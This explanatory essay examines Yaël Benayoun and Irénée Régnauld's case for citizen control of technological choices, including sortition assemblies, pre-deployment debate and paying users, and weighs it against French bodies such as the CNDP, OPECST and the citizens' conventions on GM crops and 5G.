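# Yaël Benayoun's proposals for democratic control of technological choices

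## Who Yaël Benayoun is and why she calls technology a political choice

Yaël Benayoun is a French author and campaigner who argues that citizens should help decide which technologies their society builds and uses. She co-founded Le Mouton numérique ("The Digital Sheep"), an association that works on the social, political and environmental issues raised by digital technology. With Irénée Régnauld, another of its co-founders, she wrote *Technologies partout, démocratie nulle part* ("Technologies everywhere, democracy nowhere"), which FYP Éditions published in 2020. Its subtitle translates as "a plea for technological choices to become everyone's business".

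The idea behind the book is that citizens, and not only experts, firms and governments, should help decide which technologies a society develops and uses. French writers call this *démocratie technique*, or technical democracy. The demand is decades older than the book. Régnauld (2026) recalls in *La sommation technologique* that in 1976 anti-nuclear activists camped at Mépieu, near the site of the future Superphénix reactor, and called for a genuine democratic debate on the project. Several hundred riot police put the protest down, and four people ended up in hospital.

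The philosopher Adeline Barbin has since made the case in general terms in her book *La démocratie des techniques*. According to Deprez's (2025) summary, she argues that culture and social interests shape inventions, which in turn change them. Technology therefore concerns everyone, which makes it a matter for democracy. Barbin argues that democratic control of technology is both desirable and possible.

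Whether democratic control of technology is possible depends largely on procedures. A citizens' convention is a group of citizens who hear experts, deliberate over several sessions and issue recommendations. Organisers usually pick the members by lot (sortition) and often adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population. Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely social, political and environmental effects, meant to inform a decision about it. It need not involve ordinary citizens. Members of the French parliament's assessment office, Opecst, held a public hearing on 2 April 2026 about where AI is going and which innovations suit which uses, according to the office's *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026). Deployment means putting a technology into use, as distinct from researching or building it.

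Few statements by Benayoun alone are on record. The fullest comes from a round table at the Fonda, a French organisation that studies and supports voluntary associations, which published the exchange in *Numérisation de la société* under the names Benayoun, Comblez and Marti. The published account is undated, but one speaker mentions Bard, a chatbot that Google launched in 2023 and renamed early in 2024, so the discussion probably took place between those dates. Régnauld has been more visible since. His blog, *Mais où va le web*, lists a November 2025 interview with the newspaper *La Croix* on AI as a political question, and his own book followed in 2026. Attributing his positions to Benayoun would be a guess.

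### The book's diagnosis

In a review on his blog, *Technologies partout, démocratie nulle part*, the French network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2020) divides the book into three parts. Benayoun and Régnauld first attack the claim that nobody can stop progress. They then criticise the usual answers to critics of technology, especially "ethical tech". They end with proposals, including citizens' conferences and a permanent assembly chosen by lot, and with five accounts of citizens who have deliberated on technical subjects.

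The first part criticizes how promoters of a technology repeat that there is no choice, that progress does not stop and that the country must catch up, until people no longer discuss whether to adopt it. Bortzmeyer finds this discourse anti-political as well as anti-democratic, because it denies that there is anything to decide. He also points out that a country that has fallen behind has evidently managed to hold progress back, which contradicts the claim that progress does not stop.

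Régnauld made a related point in an interview with Alternatives Économiques (2020), where he called forecasts of growing data consumption self-fulfilling prophecies. Planners use these forecasts to justify new mobile networks, and the added capacity makes the growth possible, so the forecasts come true partly because planners acted on them. If he is right, a technology can look inevitable in hindsight even where a different decision would have produced a different result. His argument implies that the forecast is poor evidence that demand would have risen without the network, but not that demand would have stayed flat.

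### How a debate on ethics can hide the decision

The book's most useful example is in the second part. Advertising companies installed active screens that captured the personal data of people walking past, and people debated whether this surveillance was ethical and complied with data protection law. According to Bortzmeyer, Benayoun and Régnauld see that debate as a way to avoid the more basic question of whether the screens are a good idea at all, since they use energy and distract passers-by who didn't ask for them.

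The privacy debate could have ended with the company agreeing to anonymise its data, keep it for a shorter time or put up a notice. Each would have been a real concession, but the screen would still be on the wall. By arguing over the conditions for operating the screens, everyone involved took it for granted that they would operate. Bortzmeyer, who agrees with this part of the analysis, adds that the word "ethical" is vague enough for any firm to claim. Companies with appalling practices also have ethics charters and run ethics seminars.

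A debate on ethics protects the project under discussion only when every outcome being considered would allow the project to continue, which can be checked case by case. A legal ban on all data capture, for example, might well have destroyed the business case for the screens. The narrow question of data capture would then have also settled the broader question of whether to have the screens at all.

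Bortzmeyer thinks Benayoun and Régnauld do not always meet their own standard. They write at length about the self-driving car that must choose, just before a crash, whose life to put at risk. Human drivers almost never have the information to weigh lives in a split second, and even a car with better sensors would seldom face such a clear-cut choice. He regards the dilemma as the kind of distraction they warn against, discussed while nobody is discussing what the use of cars does to a society.

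### Compulsory connection

At the Fonda, Benayoun began by objecting to the French term *le numérique*, "the digital", because it treats the Internet, artificial intelligence, an office program and a government platform as one thing, though they are very different technically and socially. The singular noun makes it hard to favour one and refuse another. It also hides the mines, refineries and polluted water behind the devices. But she thought the word did refer to something real, which she called the obligation to connect. People now need to be online to claim their rights, whether they want to or not.

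People usually treat this as a problem of skills. Valérie Comblez, who works for a federation of social centres in Picardy, cited official statistics at the same round table showing that 15.4% of the French population either lacked basic digital skills or did not use the Internet in 2021. Her centres are training staff to help residents, with a target of 66 employees in 48 places. Benayoun did not dispute the need, but said, "It is not only a question of skills: it is a political choice."

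Her example was the prefecture of Seine-Saint-Denis, the state office that handles residence permits in a département just north-east of Paris. Foreign nationals who want to renew a permit there must book an appointment online, and Benayoun said that the prefecture released only 100 slots a month. Applicants take repeated screenshots to prove that they tried to book and found nothing. She called this a policy of restricting access to rights. Helpers at social centres can teach people to use the booking page, but they cannot add appointments.

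Benayoun gave no source or month for the figure of 100, but many others have reported the shortage. In a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy complained that the Seine-Saint-Denis prefecture was giving most of its slots to people who had already won a court order for one, and that a black market in appointments had developed. That would explain the screenshots. When people can't book online, the way to get an appointment is through a judge, who wants evidence of failed attempts.

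Others had interpreted the situation as she did. Droits & Libertés, the magazine of the French human rights league, argued in *Dématérialisation* (2022) that moving services online had let prefectures drastically and discreetly cut the number of appointments for foreigners. It also quoted a ruling on French Guiana that bears directly on Benayoun's phrase. The prefect there had in effect made online services compulsory and the only option, although no legal provision required foreign nationals to use them. In that case, at least, the obligation to connect came from an administrator's decision. La Cimade (2024), an association that assists migrants, likewise wrote that online procedures conceal political choices about how to receive people and how to allocate staff and money.

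There is also official evidence from a related system, the platform on which foreign nationals file the permit application itself. In *L'Administration numérique pour les étrangers en France (ANEF)* (December 2024), the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, attributes "massive" violations of users' rights to the move online.

Benayoun's remark covers two decisions. The first is how many appointments to offer, which has little to do with technology, since a prefecture could understaff a physical counter just as easily. The second is to make the website the only way to get an appointment, which makes the shortage less visible. Neighbours and journalists can see a queue on the pavement at dawn, but only the person refreshing a booking page sees that it has no free slots. The software did not cause the shortage, but it made the shortage easier to sustain. The evidence supports this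 better than the stronger claim that digitisation shuts people out.

### Who sets the norms of use

Benayoun's other example, from private business, is the supermarket self-checkout, which the French business press covered widely from about 2018. As she remembers it, the coverage presented the machines as inevitable and as a relief for cashiers, whose work is physically hard. In her account, self-checkouts already existed, and they spread when they did because supermarket chains, which compete fiercely, were responding to Amazon's launch of a shop without staff. She adds that the work did not get easier. An attendant now stands all day watching six machines, and customers no longer say hello.

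From this she concluded more generally that what matters is who decides the norms of use, and that industrial firms now mostly decide them, according to the state of the market. She seems to use "norm of use" to mean what people come to treat as the ordinary way of doing something, such as scanning their own shopping.

Benayoun's causal claim is weakly supported. She offered no company documents or sales figures to connect French checkouts with Amazon, and the wish to save on wages would explain the machines equally well. Her conclusion holds either way, because the retailers decided for commercial reasons, and neither cashiers nor customers had a formal part in the decision. The claim that the job became harder would need separate evidence from the attendants.

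Benayoun is not hostile to digital technology, which she credited with helping #MeToo and Black Lives Matter to organise and with opening politics to disabled people for whom marches and meetings are difficult. She wanted to know what conditions would allow it to serve the general interest, and pointed to free-software developers, popular education groups and feminist collectives already working on this. She objected that citizens come in at the end of the process, once the services are already online, and wanted designers to involve users earlier and pay them for taking part.

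### Unlike struggles, and machines that seem to act

Bortzmeyer sympathises with the book, but his strongest criticism is that Benayoun and Régnauld group very different conflicts together. Amazon warehouse workers who protest against their conditions, he writes, are fighting exploitation, and it makes no difference that their employer is a tech company. The Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century, feared unemployment and misery more than they hated machines. Uber drivers who want the status of employees have little in common with householders who refuse Linky, the French smart electricity meter.

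The objection has some force against an author who complains that *le numérique* lumps unlike things together. It also matters in practice, because a driver who wants an employment contract needs labour law and would gain little from a citizens' convention. But labour disputes are harder to separate from disputes about technology than Bortzmeyer suggests. If Benayoun is right about the checkout attendants, the machine changed what the job consists of, which a wage settlement would not address. Régnauld likewise says that language models at work shift tasks, speed up the pace and change who has power over whom. In all the book's cases, the people affected had no say beforehand, which is a good reason to discuss the cases together but not to expect a single remedy.

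Bortzmeyer also criticises the authors for sometimes treating technology as an independent being, as when they announce that a technique will have certain consequences. He thinks this habit is dangerous because it takes the politics out of the debate. Cars, for example, did not spread by themselves; people decided to tear up railway lines in their favour.

Régnauld had said much the same five days before the review appeared. He told Alternatives Économiques that technologies do not come about on their own by laws of evolution, and that groups with different political visions fight over how to define and deploy them. Since Régnauld, one of the authors, expressly rejects the theory that technology is autonomous, the charge cannot be that they hold it. But in the same answer he said that a technology, once deployed, confirms and even widens the political and cultural horizon of its promoters.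 Bortzmeyer had this sort of prediction about technology's effects in mind.

The slip is hard to avoid for anyone who wants a debate before deployment. That debate requires people to say what they expect a technology to do, and "this device will isolate people" is quicker to say than a forecast that names the owner, the rules and the users. Benayoun's account of the self-checkouts is more specific. She identifies the chains that bought the machines, the competitor they were watching and the worker who ended up standing beside them, so a reader can see who might have decided otherwise at each point.

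## What Benayoun and Régnauld propose

In their 2020 book, Benayoun and Régnauld first want people to believe again that a democracy can make decisions about technology. Bortzmeyer likes the reminder that France set up its social security system when the country was ruined by war. Their other proposals concern who would decide, when, and with what authority.

### A permanent assembly drawn by lot

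Régnauld told Alternatives Économiques that the book defends a permanent assembly of citizens, drawn by lot and with real powers. He thought the government had recently dismissed what the Citizens' Convention on Climate wanted on 5G, and this made him doubt the use of one-off conventions. Unlike a convention that dissolves after it reports, a permanent assembly can object when ministers drop its recommendations, and it might also take up a subject before a government asks it to.

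The assembly would therefore consist of ordinary citizens, continue beyond any single question and have more than advisory power. Régnauld did not specify its size, its budget, how long members would serve or who would choose the experts they hear. "Real powers" could mean only that ministers must answer the assembly in public. A stronger version would let it put a bill before parliament or suspend a deployment for some months, and the strongest would give it a veto. Under Article 3 of the French constitution, the people exercise sovereignty through their representatives and by referendum, so a veto over parliament would probably require a constitutional amendment. Requiring ministers to answer might take only an ordinary law.

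He also left open who would set the agenda, which matters as much as the legal powers. If ministers choose the subjects, the assembly may never discuss the technologies those ministers most want to build. If the members choose, they need a way to find out what ministries and firms are planning, and firms usually keep this secret.

Other supporters of citizens' assemblies disagree about whether they should be permanent and how much power they should have. Claudia Chwalisz, quoted at the head of de Briey and Minsart's *Les assemblées citoyennes tirées au sort, un renouveau démocratique ?* (2023), wants assemblies to move beyond advising and depending on politicians' goodwill, and to take decisions. *Les conventions citoyennes, instruments d'une démocratie d'interaction* (2021), published by the French think tank Terra Nova, proposes holding conventions only two or three times in a term of office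 and expressly rejects a permanent institution. It also withdraws an earlier claim that the scheme would put the government under an obligation, and speaks instead of political responsibility, or of obligation in a moral sense.

A rare convention probably gets more attention from ministers and the press than a standing body would, and a permanent assembly could easily turn into one more advisory council. But two or three conventions a term would not cover most technical decisions.

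Sortition also doesn't guarantee a cross-section of the population, because people can decline. When organisers recruited 105 people for Scotland's climate assembly, the response rate was 4.4%. A permanent assembly would presumably take more of its members' time, so even more people might refuse unless the state paid them and protected their jobs.

### Debate and assessment before deployment

Benayoun and Régnauld want citizens to debate a technology before anyone deploys it. According to Bortzmeyer, they want people to be able to accept one technology, hesitate over another and turn down a third, rather than refuse everything on principle. They prefer the citizens' conference, a format similar to a citizens' convention. Régnauld also pointed to existing procedures, such as those of the Commission nationale du débat public (CNDP), the public body that organises debates on large projects.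 He thinks that bringing experts, politicians, industry and citizens into the same discussion raises the level of debate and helps to contain conspiracy theories.

In the book, the criterion for these debates is whether the technology will favour authoritarian tendencies or democracy. Neither Bortzmeyer nor Régnauld explains who would commission the assessment or whether a bad result would stop the project.

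In Alternatives Économiques, Régnauld complained that the authorities had chosen 5G before asking what kind of society people wanted, putting the means before the ends. He would have started from France's target of dividing its CO2 emissions by six by 2050, and asked whether and how 5G would help meet it. He also wanted to ask what would happen if France did without 5G, which he called the forbidden question. Asking it would lead people to discuss limits, as they already have with cloning and anti-personnel mines.

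The question about emissions can be answered in principle, though Régnauld admitted that nobody really knows how to calculate digital technology's overall contribution. The political test is harder to apply because the same database can help a ministry pay benefits on time and help the police find people, and assessors would disagree about which use to expect.

Barbin's work on technical democracy offers a more usable version. Deprez explains in *To your machines, citizens!* that Barbin judges how democratic a technique is by whether people can take an active part in determining the values it incorporates or permits. Barbin also borrows social critic Ivan Illich's idea of conviviality, which is a technique's capacity to preserve or increase the autonomy of its users and of others. Assessors could ask, for example, whether users can repair a technology, switch it off or get the same result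 another way.

To show how designers build values into technology, Deprez cites the first underground trains, whose doors passengers could open while the train was moving, and home washing machines, which suit nuclear families. His third example, that farmers must buy genetically modified seeds again every year because the seeds are sterile, is less sound. Seed companies developed sterile seeds but never brought them to market, and patents and licences are the main reason farmers can't replant. A legislature can change the licensing rules without changing the seed, so assessors who looked only at the technology itself would miss many of the choices that determine who benefits from it.

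### Paying users to take part

The proposal to pay users comes from Benayoun alone. In the discussion she and colleagues held at the Fonda, she wanted money set aside for users who join the groups that think about technologies, because she said they won't be able to take part otherwise. Pierre-Antoine Marti of Futuribles International, which studies possible futures, agreed with her and wanted citizens, social organisations and public authorities to join in before design begins.

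Her argument for payment is good. The engineers, officials and lobbyists in such a meeting are usually there on a salary, while a cleaner who attends may lose a day's wages. Unpaid panels therefore tend to attract people with spare time or a professional interest. France already compensates jurors. Benayoun did not say who should pay. Users paid by a company may hesitate to tell it that its product should not exist, so a public fund would be safer.

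She also did not say what power the users would have. Foreign nationals on a design panel for the Seine-Saint-Denis booking page might well have asked for a waiting list, or for a receipt proving that they had tried to book, which would have spared them the screenshots. But they could not have added any appointments. Without a right to reject the project or to question the resources behind it, paid users could, like the critics of the advertising screens, end up improving the terms of something that others had already decided.

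### A role for workers

The proposal for workers is the least developed. Benayoun's account of the self-checkouts implies that cashiers should have had a say, but she described no procedure for giving them one. Bortzmeyer reports no specific proposal for workers among the book's solutions.

French employers must already consult elected staff representatives on certain decisions, so anyone making a new proposal would have to specify what it adds. That could be earlier notice, money for independent experts or a power to block decisions. In the self-checkout case, earlier notice would probably have mattered most. Once a supermarket chain has signed the purchase contract, staff can still negotiate over stools and breaks but have little chance of changing the decision to buy.

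### Why Régnauld prefers deliberation to a referendum

Some opponents of 5G called for a referendum. Régnauld told Alternatives Économiques that this was a bad tool for the purpose, because it forces a yes-or-no answer on a complex subject. He said there were several ways to deploy 5G and still time to discuss them. He thought people were demanding a vote out of exasperation, as their last option.

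Deliberation lets people reach answers that a referendum ballot leaves out. A convention could recommend covering factories but not homes, for example, or making operators share masts, or waiting until someone has measured the energy use. Voters who say no in a referendum could want any of these things, or just want to punish the government.

But his argument is hard to reconcile with the book's complaint about the advertising screens. Whether to have them at all is a yes-or-no question, which a referendum would have put to voters. A convention that spends its weekends discussing ways to deploy a network may never consider whether to build it.

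A referendum also has a known effect and a claim to speak for everyone who could vote, both of which the assembly, as proposed, still lacks. It need not be crude, since Swiss voters can approve both a popular initiative and parliament's counter-proposal, then say which they prefer if both pass. Ireland has combined the two methods. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair studied the country's abortion law and recommended changing it in 2017, and voters approved the constitutional change in a referendum the following year. Régnauld's objection is strong against starting with a referendum, but much weaker against ending with one, after an assembly has worked out which question is worth asking.

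### Whether citizens know enough

Bortzmeyer finds the book's five accounts of citizen participation interesting, but he thinks the book neglects the need for knowledge. In an election, he writes, a person who has taken the time to study a subject has the same vote as one who has not watched a single YouTube video about it. Pollsters once asked the French whether chloroquine was effective against Covid-19, which he considers absurd because nobody knew what effort the respondents had made to find out. He thinks people should learn something about a technical subject before deciding on it, though they don't need to be professionals, and he finds politicians lacking here too.

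This criticism applies more to polls and referendums than to sortition. Bortzmeyer himself grants that members of a citizens' conference have the chance to learn about the subject, which most voters never take. But members learn from invited experts, so whoever chooses those experts has a great deal of influence, and the proposal does not specify who that is. The rest of the country also knows no more than before, and may see no reason to accept the conclusions of a hundred or so strangers.

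Barbin defends citizens' competence on other grounds. According to Deprez, she rejects the "deficit model", in which experts give neutral facts to an ignorant public. She also rejects the consultation model that has tended to replace it, because its purpose is to make innovations acceptable. For example, European labels on genetically modified food let shoppers decide what to buy but give them no say on whether such crops are wise.

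Barbin would involve citizens as early as possible, even in decisions about research. They would help decide which goals scientists pursue, which subjects they study and which methods society allows, but they would not settle scientific results. She sees no reason why scientists alone, and in practice a minority of them, should set priorities that concern everyone. Research is already under political management, as grant applicants know, so she thinks the only question is how to make that management more democratic.

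This answers well the charge that laypeople can't do science, since nobody is asking them to. It answers Bortzmeyer less well, because people also need facts to choose goals sensibly. Someone weighing a mobile network against a climate target has to know roughly how much electricity the network will use. Barbin also leaves results to the scientists and goals to everybody, which looks rather like the separation of facts from values that she criticises in the two models. She establishes that citizens are entitled to take part, but whether they decide well depends on how much time and teaching they get and how the experts are chosen, which Benayoun and Régnauld would have to specify.

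### Deciding before the effects are known

Bortzmeyer's other objection, which is harder to meet, is that a technology's effects often surprise even its creators and change over time. He doubts that debates held before the Internet was deployed would have predicted what happened, since the Internet of the 1980s did not already contain the beginnings of today's Facebook.

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, firms have invested in it and users have arranged their lives around it, so changing it is slow and expensive. When Benayoun complains that citizens get involved only once the services are online, she is describing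 this late stage. Bortzmeyer's reply amounts to saying that trying to control a technology earlier would be guesswork.

Collingridge himself advised relying less on prediction and favouring decisions that are easy to correct. This could mean authorising a small deployment first, agreeing beforehand what to measure, keeping the old service running and setting a date when the permission expires unless renewed. A supermarket chain could try self-checkouts in ten shops for a year with the staffed tills still open, then ask the attendants whether their work had become harder. Such a trial would also produce the evidence missing from Benayoun's account. A prefecture could keep its counter open while testing a booking page, and compare who got appointments through each.

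The approach works less well for some technologies:

- Some effects appear only at scale. A trial of Facebook with 5,000 users would have revealed little about a network with billions.
- Some projects are hard to undo. Nobody can try out a nuclear power station for a year and then put the site back as it was.
- Trials create their own supporters, including the supplier and the managers who announced the scheme, and these people will press for renewal whatever the results.

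Deciding in stages therefore answers Bortzmeyer's objection fairly well for public services and tools at work, but poorly for large networks and heavy infrastructure. In those harder cases citizens would have to rely on poor forecasts, as governments and investors do now, and it would make sense to consider how much damage a mistake would do and who would suffer it. The Facebook example also slightly supports Benayoun and Régnauld. If Facebook was not already taking shape in the 1980s, then people made it what it is through later decisions about personal data, advertising and takeovers, and citizens could have debated each of those decisions at the time.

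In a staged trial, somebody also has to come back, read the results and stop the trial if necessary. A convention that has dissolved can't do this, and two or three conventions a term could not keep up with many trials. This seems a better argument for a permanent assembly than Régnauld's, which rested on one government's treatment of one convention. It also suggests that "real powers" could mean just the power to refuse a renewal.

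### What Régnauld added in 2026

Régnauld wrote *La sommation technologique* ("The technological summons"), which La Fabrique published in September 2026, without Benayoun. The programme in it is his alone.

In the introduction, Régnauld argues for democratic control of technological design. People would reduce what needs reducing and assign the rest to social purposes they have openly deliberated. He asks which institutions, counter-powers and forms of ownership could achieve this, and starts with unions in the workplace. Public services and local authorities would prepare the discussion of uses and needs. He also wants a right not to digitise some activities, or to "de-digitise" them. He would socialise, under democratic control, the infrastructure that neither the market nor authoritarian states can be trusted with. His list does not include an assembly drawn by lot.

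The 2020 proposals that Régnauld and Bortzmeyer describe mostly concern procedure and depend on a government willing to listen. The 2026 list relies more on people who have some power of their own. Staff can strike, and a public owner of a data centre can decide what to run in it without first persuading a company. Régnauld partly explains this in the introduction by noting that activists can occupy the site of a reservoir, while digital infrastructure is scattered and harder to target politically. He welcomes the local campaigns against data centres (one group had counted about fifteen by December 2025), but thinks they won't be enough unless someone also challenges the choices that make the centres necessary.

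Régnauld also argues with other critics of technology. Hors Série's *Un technofascisme à la française* (2026), which presents a filmed interview with him, describes his position as a way out of the stand-off between a powerless, socially unacceptable refusal of all technology and a resigned acceptance of it. Guillaud (2026), in *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, welcomes this position and thinks it helps readers overcome the powerlessness that enthusiasts and opponents of technology both encourage. The historians Allier and Lapière-Bourrély are more critical. Their *Qu'est-ce que la technocritique ?* (2026) answers Régnauld by returning to the foundations of the critique of technology and stressing the material side of technologies.

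The right not to digitise is the most distinctive addition, and it bears directly on the Collingridge dilemma. If people keep a legal right to use a counter, nobody has to predict the effects of a booking website, because people can go to the counter when the website fails them. Régnauld's introduction leaves open whether individuals, staff or whole towns would hold the right. The right would also cost money, since prefectures would have to staff a counter as well as run a website, and queues at the counter could replace the shortage of appointments in Seine-Saint-Denis.

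## How the proposals compare with French consultative bodies

France already has permanent bodies that debate or assess technical projects, and since 2019 its governments have also called national citizens' conventions. None of them can veto a deployment. They differ mainly in how early they act and in whether anyone has to respond to them.

### Who raises the question and who must reply

The CNDP comes closest to providing the debate before deployment that Benayoun and Régnauld want. It covers projects and policies that affect the environment, according to its user guide (2021). Cost and size largely determine which projects are referred to it. Under its referral rules (2026), developers must refer any new nuclear power site, any new railway longer than 40 kilometres and any industrial plant costing more than €600 million. The commission then chooses a full public debate or a supervised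 consultation, or decides that neither is necessary. Since a 2016 reform, 10,000 citizens can also refer some large projects, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale.

A CNDP debate has legal effects, though it does not bind the developer. Under the environment code, the developer has three months after the final report to publish a decision on whether and how to proceed with the project. The formal public inquiry that comes before a permit cannot open until that report is out. Politicians can still act before the debate ends. In January 2023, during the CNDP debate on new reactors at Penly in Normandy, the Senate voted to drop the target of cutting nuclear power to half of French electricity.

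Mobile networks are not on the list of projects that developers must refer to the CNDP. The rules expressly exempt the multi-year energy programme and the national low-carbon strategy, which shape many technical choices. But ministers can refer a planned reform of any policy with a major effect on the environment or land use, and the CNDP must then hold a debate. In 2009 the government asked it to hold a debate on nanotechnology. Opponents who thought the state had already decided disrupted several meetings.

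The CNDP's remit is in dispute. An opinion piece on cdurable.info (2025) complained of a campaign to abolish the commission or remove industrial projects from its remit. The thresholds dated March 2026 still included industrial plants.

OPECST, the parliamentary office, assesses technology without a citizens' panel. Parliament could not independently judge the government's nuclear, space and cable programmes, so it created the office in 1983, according to OPECST (2023). The office's rapporteurs can inspect state bodies and demand documents, and in 2011 two of them made surprise visits to nuclear power stations. Citizens' groups may speak at its hearings, but only deputies and senators write the conclusions. One hearing dealt with the prospects opened up by 5G, according to the Assemblée nationale's *L'Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques*.

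The Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE) is a constitutional advisory chamber of unions, employers and associations. Since a 2021 reform, it can also draw citizens by lot to take part in its work, and it has hosted the national citizens' conventions.

| Body | When it acts | Who sets the question | Who takes part | Does the result bind? | What reply the government owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
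| CNDP | While a large project or plan is in preparation | The developer or ministry; for some projects, 10,000 citizens | Anyone who wishes | No | After a full debate, the developer (sometimes the state) must publish a decision within three months |
| OPECST | On referral, or when a law requires an assessment | A parliamentary committee or the bureau of either chamber | 18 deputies and 18 senators, who hear experts and interested groups | No | None |
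| CESE | Before certain planning bills, on referral or on its own initiative | Government, parliament, the CESE itself or 150,000 petitioners | 175 members from organised groups | No | By custom, an official reaction |
| National conventions | When the government calls one | The prime minister | Roughly 130 to 190 citizens drawn by lot | No | Whatever ministers or the president promised |
| Benayoun and Régnauld's assembly | Permanently | Not specified | Citizens drawn by lot | "Real powers", not defined | Not specified |

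A permanent assembly drawn by lot would have some precedent in France. Courant and Reber note in *Enquête pluridisciplinaire pour analyser un processus délibératif complexe* that the country has had one since 1969, the Conseil supérieur de la fonction militaire. Its 80 members, drawn from all ranks and services of the armed forces, report to the defence minister twice a year. The council shows that such a body can last for decades, though it only advises and serves a single profession.

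### The 1998 conference on genetically modified crops

France first put a national technology policy to a citizens' panel after its usual procedure had broken down. In *Between Consensus and Citizens*, Marris and Joly (1999) trace the breakdown to Bt176, an insect-resistant maize that Ciba-Geigy wanted to sell across the European Union. In June 1996, France was the only member state to vote for it. The European Commission still approved the maize that December, and two months later the French government allowed people to import and eat it but not to grow it. The chair of the state's expert committee resigned the next day.

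In November 1997 a new left-green French government authorised farmers to grow Bt176, a genetically modified (GM) maize. In the same press release it announced a public debate on GM crops, using a Danish format built around a panel of citizens. Campaigners called the authorisation a fait accompli, and at the panel's first training weekend one member asked what was left for it to do.

Ministers handed the conference to OPECST, whose president, the Socialist deputy Jean-Yves Le Déaut, had six months to organise it, while the Danes usually allow a year. A marketing agency recruited the panel, because the organisers feared that pressure groups would plant people if the places were advertised in the press. The steering committee consisted of seven academics, with nobody from industry or campaign groups, and several environmental groups refused to take part.

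Joly, Marris and Hermitte (2003), in *À la recherche d'une « démocratie technique »*, studied the panel through video recordings and interviews. The fourteen citizens trained for two weekends, then questioned 27 experts in public over a day and a half. They limited opening statements to five minutes and spent the rest of the time making the experts argue with one another. They then wrote their report in private in 20 hours, working through the night, and presented it on 22 June.

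The panel is good evidence that laypeople can handle a technical subject. Its members concentrated on what the specialists had failed to settle, rather than trying to become minor experts. The organisers had also looked for people with no stake in the subject, which had a drawback. One woman dropped out when she learned that genetic engineering moves genes between species and even between kingdoms. A panel that loses the people most disturbed by a technology will tend to be less critical of it than the general population.

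Observers summed up the advice as "yes, but". The panel accepted GM crops on several conditions:

- clear labelling, with separate supply chains for GM and other products
- a role for representatives of society in the regulatory system
- new laws on who pays if harm appears later
- more public research, especially on ecological risks
- no antibiotic-resistance marker genes, which developers used to check that a modification had worked.

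Part of the panel also wanted a moratorium until the government had met these conditions.

Le Déaut submitted his own report eight days later, which backed most of the panel's requests. On 30 July the government authorised two more varieties of GM maize. It suspended oilseed rape and similar plants for two years because they can cross with wild relatives, and promised labelling and traceability. It chose to examine the marker genes case by case rather than ban them.

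Marris and Joly found this policy essentially the same as the one announced before the conference. In their view, the panel gave legitimacy to a position that was still contested inside the government, and ministers went further on labelling than they had before. Joly and colleagues add that the panel raised the question of who would be liable for damage, which had not been on the political agenda. These effects are real, but they are hard to separate from those of the pressure that campaigners and supermarkets were already applying.

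The government never answered the panel directly and responded only to Le Déaut's report. Ministers also failed to react to the economic and social council's 1999 report on GM crops, although custom required it, so lay panels were not singled out. Joly and colleagues wanted a legal duty to consider such advice and to report what had come of it. When the food safety agency found GM traces in conventional maize seed in 2001, the European commissioner for consumers said people would have to put up with them. This went against the panel's condition that shoppers keep a real choice. According to the newsletter Inf'OGM, members of the 1998 panel remarked at a later round of expert debates that they had already said many of the same things.

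### The climate convention and 5G

The Citizens' Convention on Climate was much larger. Its 150 members were drawn by lot to match the population on six criteria. They met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". Courant and Reber put the full cost at €6.66 million. President Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter", and on 29 June 2020 he accepted all but three.

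The convention had also asked for a moratorium on 5G pending an assessment of its effects on health and the climate, and this was not among the president's three exceptions. In *La 5G coûte que coûte, au mépris de la démocratie ?*, a written question to the prime minister that September, the left-wing deputy Ruffin put support among the members at 98%. They voted on proposals in groups, so this figure is probably the vote for a package of digital measures. Ruffin also said that the ministers for ecology and health had written to the prime minister, asking him to wait for the health safety agency, Anses.

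The government opened the frequency auction on 29 September anyway and raised about €2.8 billion. Ruffin's question lapsed in 2022, when his term ended.

The government had some reason to hurry, because EU law required member states to make the main 5G band available by the end of 2020. The studies came too late to affect the sale. In December 2020 the High Council on Climate, an official advisory body, estimated that 5G could add between 2.7 and 6.7 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent to annual emissions by 2030. In April 2021 Anses reported that new health risks were unlikely on the available evidence. The convention was therefore right to want the climate question answered first, though its concern about health turned out to have less support. Delaying the sale by about seven months would have let ministers see both results first.

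Some towns tried to hold the debate that the government had refused. Bouté (2020) notes in *Débats 5G* that mayors have no say over frequencies but can contest individual masts under planning rules. Grenoble imposed a de facto moratorium by refusing all work to install 5G antennas. A town can slow a network's rollout this way, but it can't decide whether the country should have the network.

The government's response on 5G was not typical of how it treated the convention. Courant and Reber dispute the popular claim that it adopted nothing, citing a February 2021 count by *Le Monde*. By its count, the government had taken up 18 of the 146 accepted proposals in full and 78 in part, and had dropped 23. Courant and Reber stress that accounting for a decision means giving reasons for it, not adopting every proposal. Still, taking up 18 of 146 in full is poor by the standard of "without filter".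 At their last session that month, members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used their work.

Much of the dilution happened after the report. The president invited members to defend their measures in the ministries drafting the climate bill. Most members interviewed left frustrated because they felt that civil servants and interest groups used the meetings to explain why they were rejecting or changing the proposals. The members had no mandate to negotiate, and the arrangement favoured those who lived near Paris.

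### The later conventions

The next national convention, on the end of life, brought together 184 citizens between December 2022 and April 2023. About three-quarters of them favoured some form of assisted dying. The government presented a bill a year later, but it lapsed when President Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024. Deputies passed a new version at first reading in May 2025 and sent it to the Senate. The convention's advice shaped the legislation, but France still had no law on assisted dying more than two years after the convention reported.

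A third convention, on how schools and families organise children's time, reported in November 2025. Its proposals included spreading lessons over five days. Local councils would have to reorganise staff and transport to make this change, so slow progress alone would not show that ministers had ignored it. Neither this convention nor the one before it dealt with a new technology, so the GM conference and the 5G moratorium are the closest tests of what Benayoun and Régnauld propose.

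### How much power an assembly should have

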